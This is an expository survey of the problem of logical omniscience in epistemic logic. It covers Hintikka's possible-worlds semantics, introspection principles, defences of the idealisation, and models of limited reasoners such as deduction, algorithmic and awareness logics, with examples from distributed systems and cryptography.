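# Logical omniscience and introspective agents with limited deductive power

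## Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that uses formal languages to study knowledge and belief. Medieval logicians already argued over its principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the modern subject grew out of work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which interpreted statements about knowledge in terms of possible worlds. Economists and computer scientists later adopted the approach to reason about games, bargaining and networks of processors. A well-known problem with it is logical omniscience: the agents it describes know every logical truth and every logical consequence of what they know. People are not logically omniscient, and neither are computer programs, which need time and memory for every inference.

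An agent that reasons about itself faces a further difficulty. An agent that plans its own inquiries must know something about what it does and does not know, but some natural principles about such self-knowledge contradict one another once the agent can state them in general form. The two difficulties are related because a contradiction harms only an agent that can deduce it.

### Worlds that an agent's information leaves open

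In Hintikka's account, as Jago (2006) describes it, a state of knowledge is a restriction on the situations that are possible for the agent. Someone in a windowless room does not know whether it is raining, so for all she knows, her situation could be one with rain or one without. When she looks outside and sees rain, she rules out the dry situation. She knows more as fewer situations remain possible for her.

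To make this exact, logicians start with atoms, which are sentences with no internal structure, and build longer sentences with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). They then add an operator K, so that Kφ means "the agent knows that φ". A model consists of a set of possible worlds, a valuation and an accessibility relation. Each possible world is a complete and logically consistent way things could be. The valuation fixes which atoms are true at each world. The accessibility relation links each world to the worlds that the agent's information there does not rule out.

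The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a woman called Zoe, who wonders what is in her yard. Let h stand for "there is a hen in the yard" and d for "there is a dog in the yard". These two atoms give four possible worlds. Zoe has sharp hearing but cannot see the yard, the hen clucks all the time, and the dog never barks. She can therefore distinguish the worlds only by whether they contain a hen.

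| World | Hen (h) | Dog (d) | Worlds accessible from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | w1, w2 |
| w2 (actual) | yes | no | w1, w2 |
| w3 | no | yes | w3, w4 |
| w4 | no | no | w3, w4 |

One clause gives the meaning of K:

Kφ is true at a world w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w.

The atom h is true at both worlds accessible from w2, the actual world, so Kh is true at w2 and Zoe knows that there is a hen. The atom d is true at w1 and false at w2, so she does not know whether there is a dog. The clause also covers sentences about her own knowledge. Kh is true at both worlds, so KKh is true at w2, which means she knows that she knows there is a hen. She also knows that she does not know whether there is a dog, because this too is true at both worlds.

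This calculation does not refer to anything Zoe does. She knows "there is a hen or a dog" because that sentence is true at w1 and w2, whether or not she has ever thought of it.

### How the clause produces logical omniscience

Knowledge defined this way has deductive closure, meaning that an agent who knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. Suppose the agent knows both φ and φ → ψ at a world w. By the clause for K, both are true at every world accessible from w. Possible worlds obey the ordinary rules for "implies", so ψ is also true at each of those worlds, and the agent therefore knows ψ at w.

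A logical truth holds at every world of every model, so it holds at every world accessible to the agent. The agent therefore knows every logical truth.

Neither argument uses any fact about which worlds are accessible from which. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, the standard computer-science textbook on the subject, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) stress that these two properties survive every change to the accessibility relation. Giving the agent poorer or stranger information therefore leaves its powers of inference unchanged. The problem comes from assuming both that knowledge is truth at all accessible worlds and that all those worlds obey logic.

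"Logical omniscience" covers a family of properties, and later models keep some members while giving up others. Four matter most:

- Knowledge of logical truths: if φ is true at every world of every model, the agent knows φ.
- Closure under known implication, the deductive closure just derived: if the agent knows φ and knows φ → ψ, it knows ψ.
- Closure under logical equivalence: if the agent knows φ, and φ and ψ cannot differ in truth value, it knows ψ.
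- Closure under conjunction: if the agent knows φ and knows ψ, it knows φ ∧ ψ.

Some of these properties follow from others. If an agent with the first two properties knows φ and knows ψ, it also knows φ ∧ ψ. The sentence φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)) is a logical truth, so the agent knows it. Applying deductive closure once gives knowledge of ψ → (φ ∧ ψ), and applying it again gives knowledge of φ ∧ ψ. The same argument extends to anything that follows from finitely many known premises. Deductive closure alone is much weaker. It doesn't guarantee knowledge of any logical truth, because an agent that knows nothing has no premises to apply it to and so satisfies it trivially.

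Authors define logical omniscience differently. Bolander's (2003) thesis, *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, uses the term for closure under logical equivalence. Fagin and colleagues use a stronger notion, full logical omniscience, on which an agent who knows every sentence in a set, finite or infinite, knows whatever the set logically implies. They show that what a set logically implies depends on which worlds the theory admits and how it defines truth at a world. In a logic with a nonstandard reading of "not" and "implies", an agent can be fully omniscient with respect to that logic and still know p and "p implies r" without knowing r.

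### An easy inference and a hard one

In one example, a reliable source tells an agent p, "p implies q" and "q implies r". The three atoms allow eight worlds. Learning p removes the four worlds where p is false. Learning "p implies q" removes the two remaining worlds where q is false. Learning "q implies r" removes one more. r is true in the only world left, so the agent knows r as soon as it hears the third sentence, before anyone asks whether r is true.

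A person would also infer r, but she would have to infer q first and might be interrupted there. The standard model has no state for an agent that has inferred q but not yet r. With a thousand links instead of two, elimination still leaves one world, and the agent knows the last sentence in the chain as soon as it learns the final link.

The idealisation looks worse when finding the answer takes real work. With only two links, almost anyone would answer correctly within seconds. But someone who knows the rules of multiplication may not know that 8051 is 83 × 97. If she tries the prime numbers in order, she has to reject 22 of them before she reaches 83. Someone else may notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which gives (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) at once. Both start from the same information, but for several minutes only the second person knows the factors.

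The possible-worlds model cannot represent the difference between knowing an easy fact of arithmetic and knowing a hard one. If the rules of arithmetic hold at every world, then "2 + 2 = 4" and "83 × 97 = 8051" are both true at every world, so an agent who knows one knows the other. By the model's truth clause for knowledge, someone asked to factor 8051 knows the factors before starting.

A computer can factor 8051 instantly, but factoring a long enough number is impractical for programs too. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the example of computer security, where an analyst wants to reason about adversaries who cannot factor a large composite number. Some ciphers are secure only because of this limitation. In the standard model, every eavesdropper knows the factors of every number, so an analyst who relied on it would have to conclude that such ciphers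 provide no secrecy. Fagin and colleagues use the example of chess, where a player can know all the rules without knowing whether White has a winning strategy, even though the rules determine the answer.

People can fail to know what follows from their knowledge because they lack computing power, reason badly, or refuse to accept a consequence they could easily draw. In 1962, Hintikka warned against inferring that someone knows q merely because q follows from something else the person knows. Hintikka (1989) called the assumption of logical omniscience obviously mistaken. He nevertheless continued to defend the possible-worlds analysis.

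### Principles that depend on the accessibility relation

Unlike closure, four other principles each hold only if the accessibility relation has a certain property, so a theorist can accept one and reject another within the possible-worlds framework. One of them concerns belief, which logicians write with an operator B that has its own accessibility relation and the same truth clause as the knowledge operator.

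| Principle | Formula | What it requires of the accessibility relation |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | Kφ → φ | Reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
| Consistency of belief | ¬B(φ ∧ ¬φ) | Serial: from every world, at least one world is accessible |
| Positive introspection | Kφ → KKφ | Transitive: if v is accessible from w and u from v, then u is accessible from w |
| Negative introspection | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | Euclidean: if v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v |

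Factivity follows from reflexivity because the actual world is then one of the worlds where a known sentence must be true. Consistency fails only for an agent with no accessible worlds, because every sentence, even a contradiction, then counts as true at all of them.

Positive introspection follows from transitivity. Suppose the agent knows φ at w, and let v be any world accessible from w. Every world u accessible from v is also accessible from w, so φ is true at u. The agent therefore knows φ at every such v, which means that at w it knows that it knows φ. Negative introspection follows from the Euclidean condition. Suppose the agent does not know φ at w. Then φ is false at some world u accessible from w. For any v accessible from w, the Euclidean condition makes u accessible from v, so the agent does not know φ at v either. At w, it therefore knows that it does not know φ.

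Zoe's relation meets all four conditions because her worlds fall into separate groups whose members she cannot tell apart. Logicians call the resulting logic of knowledge S5. Beliefs can be false, so many logicians drop factivity for belief and keep the other three principles, which gives the logic KD45.

Nearly all philosophers accept factivity, but both introspection principles are disputed. Timothy Williamson argues against positive introspection using cases of slightly inexact observation. Hintikka accepted positive introspection and rejected negative introspection. He counted a situation as an alternative to the present one only if the agent knows at least as much in it as in the present one. A situation in which the agent has learned something new is then an alternative to the present one, but not vice versa. The relation is therefore not symmetric, so it cannot satisfy the Euclidean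 condition, since every reflexive relation that does is symmetric.

Negative introspection for knowledge also implies that an agent can never be wrong in thinking that it knows something, provided that the agent believes whatever it knows and has consistent beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Voorbraak. Suppose that such an agent believes that it knows φ when it does not. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know φ, so it believes that too. It then believes both a sentence and its negation, which contradicts the assumption that its beliefs are consistent. Yet people do make this mistake, for example when they confidently misremember a telephone number, and their error has nothing to do with long calculations.

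Combined with closure, the introspection principles also add to what the agent knows. In the chain example, as soon as the agent hears the third sentence, it knows r, knows that it knows r, and so on without end.

### Implicit and explicit knowledge

One response to these examples is to distinguish two senses of "know". An agent's implicit knowledge is everything that follows from its information, whether or not the agent has worked it out. Its explicit knowledge is what it has represented or can produce when asked. If the truth clause describes implicit knowledge, it is correct in both the chain example and the 8051 example, because the sentence r follows from what the agent heard and the factors of 8051 follow from the rules of multiplication.

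Bolander gives an example from a toy world of blocks on a floor. A robot has stored two sentences: the dotted block is on the black block, and if one thing is on another, then the second is not on the first. Someone asks the robot whether the black block is on the dotted block. Neither that claim nor its denial is among the stored sentences, so searching them gives no answer. The denial follows from the two sentences together, so the robot knows it implicitly, but it can give the answer only by applying rules of inference.

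A puzzle that Fagin and colleagues analyse with possible worlds shows how much the difference matters. Several children have been playing, and some have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child knows if she herself is muddy, and the children all answer at once. If two are muddy, both say no the first time. Each then reasons that the other would have said yes if she had seen only clean foreheads, so there must be a second muddy forehead, and it must be her own. Both say yes to the second question. With k muddy children, the muddy ones first say yes at question k, by the same reasoning with one more layer for each additional muddy child.

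The possible-worlds model predicts these answers correctly, assuming that every child draws every consequence of what she has seen and heard. A slower child might have all the information she needs and still say no, because to answer correctly she has to compute that she knows, and implicit knowledge alone is not enough for that. Her companions then cannot trust the conclusions they draw from her answer, because they assumed she was as quick as they are.

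### The observer's logic and the agent's logic

Whether logical omniscience is a problem also depends on who is using the logic. An observer can use it to describe an agent from outside. Engineers who study distributed systems, for example, attribute knowledge to processors, and even to wires and message buffers, to prove that a design works. Fagin and colleagues explain that the system's designer ascribes this knowledge. The components do not compute what they know, and no one expects them to answer questions about it. Bolander borrows an example from John McCarthy: an observer may say that a thermostat knows the heating must come on when the room gets too cold, although the thermostat contains no representation of that fact. Logical omniscience causes little trouble in such cases because the engineer or observer does the deducing.

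An agent can also use a logic to do its own reasoning. The robot in the blocks world stores sentences as axioms, runs a theorem prover on them, and comes to know the theorems it proves. Each inference takes time, so a description in which the robot already knows every theorem can't be used to predict what it will do in the next second. Errors in the logic also matter more here than in an observer's theory of the agent, which she can replace if she finds a contradiction. An agent whose own logic is contradictory can derive any sentence, including every possible answer to the question of what to do next.

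The danger arises for agents that make general statements about themselves. In the language used so far, K applies to one already formed sentence at a time. Zoe's model can therefore express that she knows that she knows about the hen, but not "some of my beliefs are false" or "everything I know is true". Bolander wants artificial agents to be able to say such things, so he treats "knows" as a predicate that applies to names of sentences, as "is true" does. This predicate approach, unlike the operator approach of Hintikka's logic, lets an agent generalise over everything it knows. Under common conditions, it also lets the agent form a knower sentence, which is provably equivalent to the claim that the agent does not know that very sentence. Principles as plain as factivity can then lead to contradiction.

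Proposals for modelling limited reasoners disagree on two questions. The first is what, if anything, should replace closure, so that the agent in the chain example can know its three premises without yet knowing r and still count as a reasoner. The second is how much an agent can say about its own knowledge before its statements become inconsistent.

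## The case for keeping logical omniscience

Defenders of the standard logic concede that no person or machine draws every consequence of what it knows. They argue that the logic still correctly describes something worth studying, and they have proposed several other readings of K in case the everyday sense of "knows" does not fit.

### Hintikka on defensible claims

In *Knowledge and Belief*, Hintikka kept his rules but reinterpreted them as rules about which combinations of claims are defensible. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, reconstructs the proposal. Suppose the agent in the chain example accepts p, "p implies q" and "q implies r", but says it does not know whether r is true. This may be accurate. Someone can then point out that the first two sentences give q, and that q and the third sentence give r. If the agent accepts both steps, it would be irrational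 to keep saying it does not know. Hintikka calls such a combination of claims indefensible. In general, the claim that an agent knows certain premises but not a certain conclusion is indefensible for that agent if an argument it would accept leads from the premises to the conclusion.

On this reading, a derivation of Kr from Kp, K(p → q) and K(q → r) identifies a fault that another person can show the agent, using only what the agent already claims to know. It does not predict what the agent will think next. Ignorance of r differs from ignorance of the weather because the agent could have reached r unaided, without any new observation, by following the consequences of its knowledge far enough. The agent can remove the fault by accepting r or, if it finds r incredible, by withdrawing one of the premises.

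Roderick Chisholm objected to the word "indefensible". He argued that if an agent has missed a consequence, the statement that it has done so is true, and the agent's neglect is what deserves criticism. Hintikka could meet this complaint by choosing another word. Jago's more serious objection is that the arguments an agent would accept do not match the logic. Almost anyone agrees at once that nothing is red all over and green all over at the same time, yet the logic has no theorem stating that the agent knows this. The logic also attributes to agents consequences too long for anyone to read, and it relies on classical inferences that some logicians reject on principle.

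Jago considers repairing the definition by replacing "an argument that the agent would accept" with "a proof". The definition then fits the logic exactly, but only because it restates the logic's rule that an agent knows whatever is provable from its knowledge. It therefore gives no independent reason to count a missed consequence as a fault.

Hintikka's notion of defensibility is convincing as a rule for responding to an argument that someone has presented, but much less so as a criticism of people who have never seen the argument. For example, once someone has been shown that 83 × 97 = 8051, she cannot reasonably say that she still does not know whether 8051 is prime. Before that, her only fault is that she has not finished searching for factors.

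### The information that a system carries

If K stands for implicit knowledge instead, the logic does not imply that an agent who misses a consequence is at fault. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker supported this reading with a theory of belief. In his account, a state is a belief because of its causes and effects. Under normal conditions it varies with the agent's surroundings, and it disposes the agent to act in ways that would satisfy the agent's desires if the belief were true. These causes and effects connect the agent to circumstances, not to sentences, so two sentences that are true in exactly the same circumstances express the same belief. If Stalnaker is right, closure under logical equivalence follows from the nature of belief and is not just a convenient simplification.

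Computer scientists had a more practical reason to adopt the implicit notion. In a distributed system, processors with separate memories exchange messages over links that may fail. Designers of such systems often say that once the sender of a packet receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave this way of talking an exact meaning. They call a possible execution of the system a run, and a moment in a run a point. At each point a processor has a view, such as the record of every message it has sent and received so far. Their definition is Hintikka's truth clause with points in place of worlds:

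A processor knows φ at a point if and only if φ is true at every point, in every possible run, where the processor has the same view.

Suppose the receiver acknowledges a packet only after it arrives. Then at every point where the sender holds an acknowledgement, the packet has arrived, so the sender knows that it has arrived. The sender's program needs only an instruction to discard its copy of the packet when the acknowledgement comes in. The designer makes the deduction once, while writing the program, and the processor never has to repeat it.

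The idealisation is even more useful for proving that a task is impossible. In the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses analyse, two generals camp on opposite hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no prior plan and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn" but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. General B sends an acknowledgement but will not attack without knowing that it arrived, and so on.

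No number of messages is enough. With no messages delivered, general B does not know of any plan. Suppose that k delivered messages are too few but k + 1 would be enough. The general who sends the last message then attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two always attack together, the other general must attack even if the last message is lost. So k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

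Assuming logical omniscience makes an impossibility result stronger. The generals in this proof reason perfectly and fail only because they lack information, so generals who reason slowly cannot succeed either. Halpern and Moses similarly argue that if a processor cannot perform an action even when it knows everything that follows from its complete history, it cannot perform the action at all.

Results about what processors can do are less secure, because a processor's history may determine that φ is true even though the processor cannot work this out in time to act on it. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that when knowledge is supposed to correspond closely to what processors can do, it often becomes crucial to define knowledge in a way that depends on computing power.

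### Perfect reasoners as an ideal

The remaining defence treats the logic as an account of an ideal reasoner. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that rationality requires logical omniscience. People call a careful mathematician rational although she has not proved every theorem, which seems to count against this requirement. Smithies replies that such everyday judgements are compatible with it and even give a reason to accept it. The compatibility is plausible, because an examiner can likewise call a script excellent without denying that a perfect script would have no mistakes.

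Yap, in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, defends the logic without treating it as a standard that reasoners should meet. She compares its models to idealised scientific models, which describe real things but leave out some of their features. A physicist may ignore friction to study how gravity moves a block down a slope, and a logician may likewise ignore the time and effort that deduction takes to study how information moves between agents. The muddy-children puzzle fits this description well if there are few enough children for the reasoning to be easy.

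In *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991), Stalnaker examined what could justify the idealisation, and his doubts carry weight because he was himself defending the possible-worlds account. A physicist can safely ignore friction only where it makes little difference to what is being explained, and the time and effort deduction takes make a great deal of difference to an agent that reasons. An agent that already knows every consequence of its information has no use for deduction and no need to deliberate about what to do given its aims and expectations. Stalnaker concluded that information processing is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". A theory of such agents can explain why someone who sees rain takes an umbrella, but not why a chess player spends ten minutes over a move.

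A related problem with treating omniscience as a standard is that it doesn't help finite agents decide which consequences are worth deriving. The agent in the chain example could use its next second to derive r, or to derive "p or it is snowing", which also follows from what it knows. An omniscient agent would know both, so the standard gives no guidance on which to derive first. Someone who spent her life deriving trivial consequences would come closer to omniscience in one sense, but we wouldn't call her more rational for it.

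Stalnaker also doubted that theorists could solve the problem just by looking at which sentences an agent has stored. Finding a stored sentence in a very large memory may take as long as a difficult calculation, while an agent may produce an unstored consequence at once. Action depends on whether the agent can access the information when it needs it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that it is hard to build a theory on this idea of access. A realistic model would drop the assumption that all information is instantly accessible, ideally without assuming anything about how the agent's mind works, such as that it stores sentences. He thinks it is not obvious that anyone can do this. Which information an agent can reach may depend on low-level details that follow no simple pattern. If so, a theorist who wants general laws has some reason to keep the idealisation, even though it misdescribes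 every actual reasoner.

### An eavesdropper with a public key

Ciphers that rely on the difficulty of factoring are a hard test for the implicit notion. Pucella (2013) explains in *Knowledge and Security* that security researchers can often state their goals as claims about knowledge. For example, a message is confidential if only authorised agents can know its contents. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but decrypting it takes a private key that is hard to recover from the public one.

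A toy version of RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, shows how the two keys are related. The recipient chooses the primes 83 and 97 and publishes their product, 8051, together with the number 5. To encrypt a number smaller than 8051, a sender raises it to the fifth power and keeps the remainder after division by 8051. The recipient recovers the original by raising this remainder to the power 3149 and again keeping the remainder after division by 8051. The recipient used the primes to find the private key, 3149, which when multiplied by 5 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 82 × 96. An eavesdropper who has only 8051 and 5 would have to factor 8051 first. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long to prevent this.

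In the standard model, the eavesdropper knows the factors of 8051, and therefore the private key and the content of every intercepted message. "The eavesdropper does not know the message" should describe what the cipher achieves, but in this model it is false whether the cipher is strong or weak. For this reason, *Privacy by Design* (2014), a position paper on building privacy into computer systems, calls standard epistemic logics unsuitable for reasoning about privacy.

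Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, make the difficulty sharper. In such a proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) gives the example of a prover who convinces a verifier that a number N is the product of two primes without revealing the primes. Cryptographers define "without revealing anything else" using a simulator, an efficient program that the verifier could run alone to generate messages like the ones it receives from the prover. If the verifier could have produced such messages itself, receiving them doesn't enable it to compute anything new.

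In the standard logic, a verifier who knows N knows its factors before the conversation starts. A prover who sends the primes therefore tells the verifier nothing new about them, just like a prover who conceals them, so the logic cannot distinguish a zero-knowledge proof from a complete leak.

Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, responded by defining a different notion, practical knowledge, which depends on what an agent can establish with limited computation. The agent may toss coins, but its running time must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They proved that the prover in a zero-knowledge proof gives the verifier no practical knowledge of any fact except the one it set out to prove. They extended the result to knowledge of how to compute something, such as the factors of a number.

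These theorems left open whether a formula about knowledge could fully characterize zero knowledge. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009), in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, found one that holds if and only if a proof is zero knowledge. Under this formula, if the verifier can find something after the conversation that stands in a given relation to the input, such as a factor of an input number, it could already do so beforehand.

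Limiting computation also gives meaning to claims about what a prover knows. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, Feige, Fiat and Shamir designed a scheme in which people prove who they are by demonstrating that they know a secret. The demonstration would be meaningless if the prover had unlimited computing power, because such a prover by definition knows everything about its inputs.

Practical knowledge is still an idealisation. Pass (2006) explains in *A precise computational approach to knowledge* that the usual cryptographic definition limits a player's knowledge by its potential computing power, regardless of which computations it has carried out. Deriving r in the chain example takes two steps, and deriving the last sentence of a thousand-link chain takes a thousand, both well within polynomial time. An agent could therefore have practical knowledge of r before inferring even q.

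### Secrets that survive unlimited reasoning

Some protocols keep a secret even from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, and the standard logic is the right tool for analyzing them. Pucella describes one for a puzzle in which Alice and Betty each draw three of seven cards and Eve gets the last one. Alice and Betty want to learn each other's cards by making announcements that Eve can hear, without letting her learn who holds any card but her own.

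Suppose Alice holds 1, 2 and 3, Betty holds 4, 5 and 6, and Eve holds 7. Following the protocol, Alice announces that her hand is one of 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 or 356. Betty can rule out every hand that contains any of her own cards, which leaves only 123. She then announces that Eve has card 7, and Alice works out Betty's hand by elimination.

Eve can rule out only the three hands that contain a 7. This leaves 123, 145, 246 and 356. Each card from 1 to 6 appears in exactly two of these four hands, so Eve considers it possible that Alice has it and possible that Betty has it. Betty's announcement only names Eve's card, which Eve already knows. Eve still cannot tell who holds any of the other six cards, and more computing power would not help her, because she has already drawn every consequence of what she heard.

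Defenders can therefore keep implicit knowledge as an upper limit on what an agent could learn from its information by thinking. A proof that an agent lacks implicit knowledge of something applies to every agent with the same information, however fast or slow it reasons. But defenders have to concede that having implicit knowledge guarantees much less, since the agent may never reach the conclusion. Hintikka himself went further in 1975 and allowed worlds with hidden contradictions in his models. Jago cites the computer scientist Moshe Vardi for the view that even if the idealised notion is justified, logicians still need a logic of explicit knowledge.

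## Knowledge as what an agent has represented or can compute

The simplest logic of explicit knowledge represents an agent's knowledge as a list of stored sentences. The agent knows φ if and only if φ is on the list. In the chain example, the list contains the three premises but not r, so the agent does not know r.

Ågotnes (2004), in *A Logic of Finite Syntactic Epistemic States*, defends the view that what an agent knows at a single moment is the list of formulas it has stored. He requires the list to be finite, as every real memory is, and imposes no other condition, so an agent may store a contradiction, or store φ without storing ¬¬φ. He argues that an agent has to carry out even an easy inference, and that using modus ponens (the rule that takes φ and φ → ψ to ψ) once does not differ in kind from using it a million times. An agent therefore does not already know a formula just because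 it could easily infer it.

A list of stored sentences alone cannot distinguish an agent that is about to infer q from one that never could. Other theorists have therefore combined such lists with rules, algorithms or possible worlds.

### A base set and its rules

In *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, Konolige (1984) proposed modeling a robot's beliefs with a base set of sentences, which the agent starts with, and a set of inference rules, which represent its powers of reasoning. The agent believes φ if and only if it can derive φ from the base set using only those rules. The rules may be logically incomplete, in which case the agent cannot derive some consequences of the base set. Konolige assumed that the agent applies its rules wherever it can.

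Suppose modus ponens is the agent's only rule. In the chain example, the agent derives q from the first two premises and r from q and the third, so it believes r. It is still far from logically omniscient. If a source tells it "p implies q" and "not q", it does not conclude "not p", because modus ponens does not apply to those premises. It can also believe two sentences without believing their conjunction, even though its beliefs are closed under modus ponens.

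Without modus ponens, an agent with the premises p, p → q and q → r believes only those three sentences. It is harder to describe an agent that has inferred q but not r. A designer could label each sentence with the number of inferences used to derive it and forbid labels above 1. The agent would then believe q but could never infer r, whereas a person interrupted after the first step can take the second later. Without such a limit, the agent immediately believes even a conclusion that takes a thousand inferences, as in the standard model. Ågotnes concludes that missing rules are rarely the real cause of ignorance. For example, a chess player who does not know whether White has a winning strategy lacks only the time to work it out.

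The deduction model works better where an agent's limits really are permanent. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, uses it to describe an eavesdropper who, unlike the one in the standard model, does not automatically know every private key. Her base set contains her observations, which are facts she can read off from her own state, such as which messages she has received. Her rules follow a description of adversaries that Dolev and Yao published in 1983:

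- If she has received a message, she has it.
- If she has an encrypted message and the key that decrypts it, she has its contents.
- If she has two messages joined together, she has each of them.

Suppose she intercepts a secret encrypted with key A, A's decryption key encrypted with key B, and B's decryption key. She can use B's decryption key to recover A's, and then use A's to read the secret. Without B's decryption key she can never derive the secret, because no rule lets her break a cipher. The rules treat even weak ciphers as unbreakable, so under them a message that a real eavesdropper could read by factoring 8051 stays secret.

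Pucella keeps the standard operator for implicit knowledge alongside the new one, so an analyst can state that Alice implicitly knows that the eavesdropper cannot compute the secret.

Kaplan and Schubert (2000) replaced rules with any finite computation that meets certain constraints. They showed that one agent can then reason soundly about another's beliefs by simulating the other's computation. In the muddy-children puzzle, a child who knew how her slow companion reasons could run his method for each number of muddy foreheads he might see, to learn what she can infer from his "no".

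### The answer of an algorithm

Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994) gave the agent an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent knows φ if and only if the algorithm returns "Yes" for φ. Konolige's agents are a special case, in which the algorithm searches for a derivation. Halpern and Pucella point out that other algorithms are hard to express as inference rules. For example, Berman, Garay and Perry (1989) studied how processors can reach agreement when some of them are faulty, and let each processor know only what follows from certain limited tests.

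Whether the agent in the chain example knows r depends on its algorithm:

| Algorithm | Answer to q | Answer to r |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the sentence in memory | ? | ? |
| Apply modus ponens once to the stored sentences, then look | Yes | ? |
| Apply modus ponens until it gives nothing new, then look | Yes | Yes |
| Check every combination of truth values for the atoms | Yes | Yes |

The last algorithm finds every consequence of the premises, including those that modus ponens misses, but it can take far longer. It checks eight combinations of truth values for three atoms and 2¹⁰⁰¹ for a chain with a thousand links, where repeated modus ponens needs only a thousand steps. The definition of algorithmic knowledge sets no limit on running time, so an agent whose algorithm would return "Yes" after a billion years already counts as knowing the answer. The designer can avoid this by making the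 algorithm return "?" after a time limit.

The definition also allows an algorithm that returns "Yes" for every sentence. Halpern and Pucella therefore single out sound algorithms, which return "Yes" only if the sentence is true at every accessible world and "No" only if it is false at one or more of them. An algorithm that searches memory is sound as long as it returns "?" for a sentence it doesn't find. Returning "No" for r would be unsound, because r is true at the only world compatible with the premises. Pucella concedes that without soundness the notion is closer to belief than to knowledge.

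### Awareness as a filter on implicit knowledge

Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic of 1988 keeps possible worlds and adds an awareness set, a set of sentences that may differ from world to world. Its clause for explicit knowledge has two conditions:

An agent explicitly knows φ at a world w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w and φ is in the agent's awareness set at w.

The first condition is implicit knowledge. In the chain example, the agent implicitly knows p, q and r, so it explicitly knows r exactly when r is in the awareness set. If the set contains just the three premises, the agent does not explicitly know r. If it contains r but not q, the agent explicitly knows r without explicitly knowing q.

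Fagin and Halpern allowed several interpretations of awareness, including the ability to compute a sentence's truth within a time limit. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, criticizes the notion for this ambiguity. The choice of interpretation also affects how much omniscience remains. Economists usually assume that an agent is aware of certain atoms and of every sentence built from them. An agent aware of "q implies r" is then aware of r, so the agent in the chain example knows r at once. Deductive closure also returns if the awareness set contains every part of each sentence in it, because an agent aware of φ → ψ is then aware of ψ. This is a natural assumption about a program that evaluates a sentence by first evaluating its parts.

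Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, object that the two conditions together are too weak. In their example, an exam shows two students a triangle with two equal sides and asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. A theorem about exterior angles shows that the angles opposite the equal sides add up to 60 degrees, and since those angles are equal, each is 30 degrees. Both students have learned the theorem and therefore know the answer implicitly, but one of them does not have the theorem in mind and never finds the sum. The exam question makes her aware of the sentence "the angle is 30 degrees", so by the 1988 clause she explicitly knows that it is true, though she cannot work it out.

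Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to require that what an agent knows be true at more worlds. They call two worlds awareness-indistinguishable for an agent if the agent is aware of the same atoms at both and those atoms have the same truth values. From the actual world, one may move to any awareness-indistinguishable world, then to any world accessible from there, and repeat these moves any number of times. The agent explicitly knows φ if and only if it is aware of every atom in φ and φ is true at every world such moves can reach.

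A variant of the chain example with three worlds shows the effect:

| World | p | q | r | Worlds accessible from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | true | true | true | w1 |
| w2 | true | false | true | w2, w3 |
| w3 | true | false | false | w2, w3 |

At w1 the agent implicitly knows p, both implications and r. Suppose it is aware of p and r but not of q. It cannot distinguish w1 from w2, and w3 is accessible from w2. Since r is false at w3, the agent does not explicitly know r, although the 1988 clause implies that it does. An agent that is also aware of q can distinguish w1 from w2 and does know r.

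The older logic cannot define the new notion of explicit knowledge, although the new logic can define the older one. However, an agent aware of every atom explicitly knows everything it knows implicitly. In the original chain example, the agent has heard and understood q, so it still knows r immediately. Kubono and Tojo deliberately leave aside the chess player who has all the relevant concepts but faces too large a search. What an agent explicitly knows also depends on which worlds the modeller includes. If w1 were the only world in the model, even the agent unaware of q would explicitly know r.

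### Worlds computed from stored sentences

In awareness logic the modeller chooses the accessible worlds and the awareness set separately, although both describe the same agent. Lorini derives the worlds from the agent's belief base, the set of sentences it has stored. Each state in his models specifies which atoms are true and what each agent's belief base contains. He then defines the rest:

- An agent explicitly believes a sentence if and only if the sentence is in its belief base.
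- A state is accessible to the agent if and only if every sentence in its belief base is true there.
- An agent implicitly believes a sentence if and only if the sentence is true at every accessible state.

When the base contains the three premises of the chain example, r is true at every accessible state, so the agent believes r implicitly. It does not believe r explicitly, because r is not in the base. If it infers r and stores it, r becomes an explicit belief. The accessible states stay the same, because r was already true at all of them. Lorini's model therefore separates reasoning, which adds sentences to the base without removing states, from learning something new about the world, which removes states.

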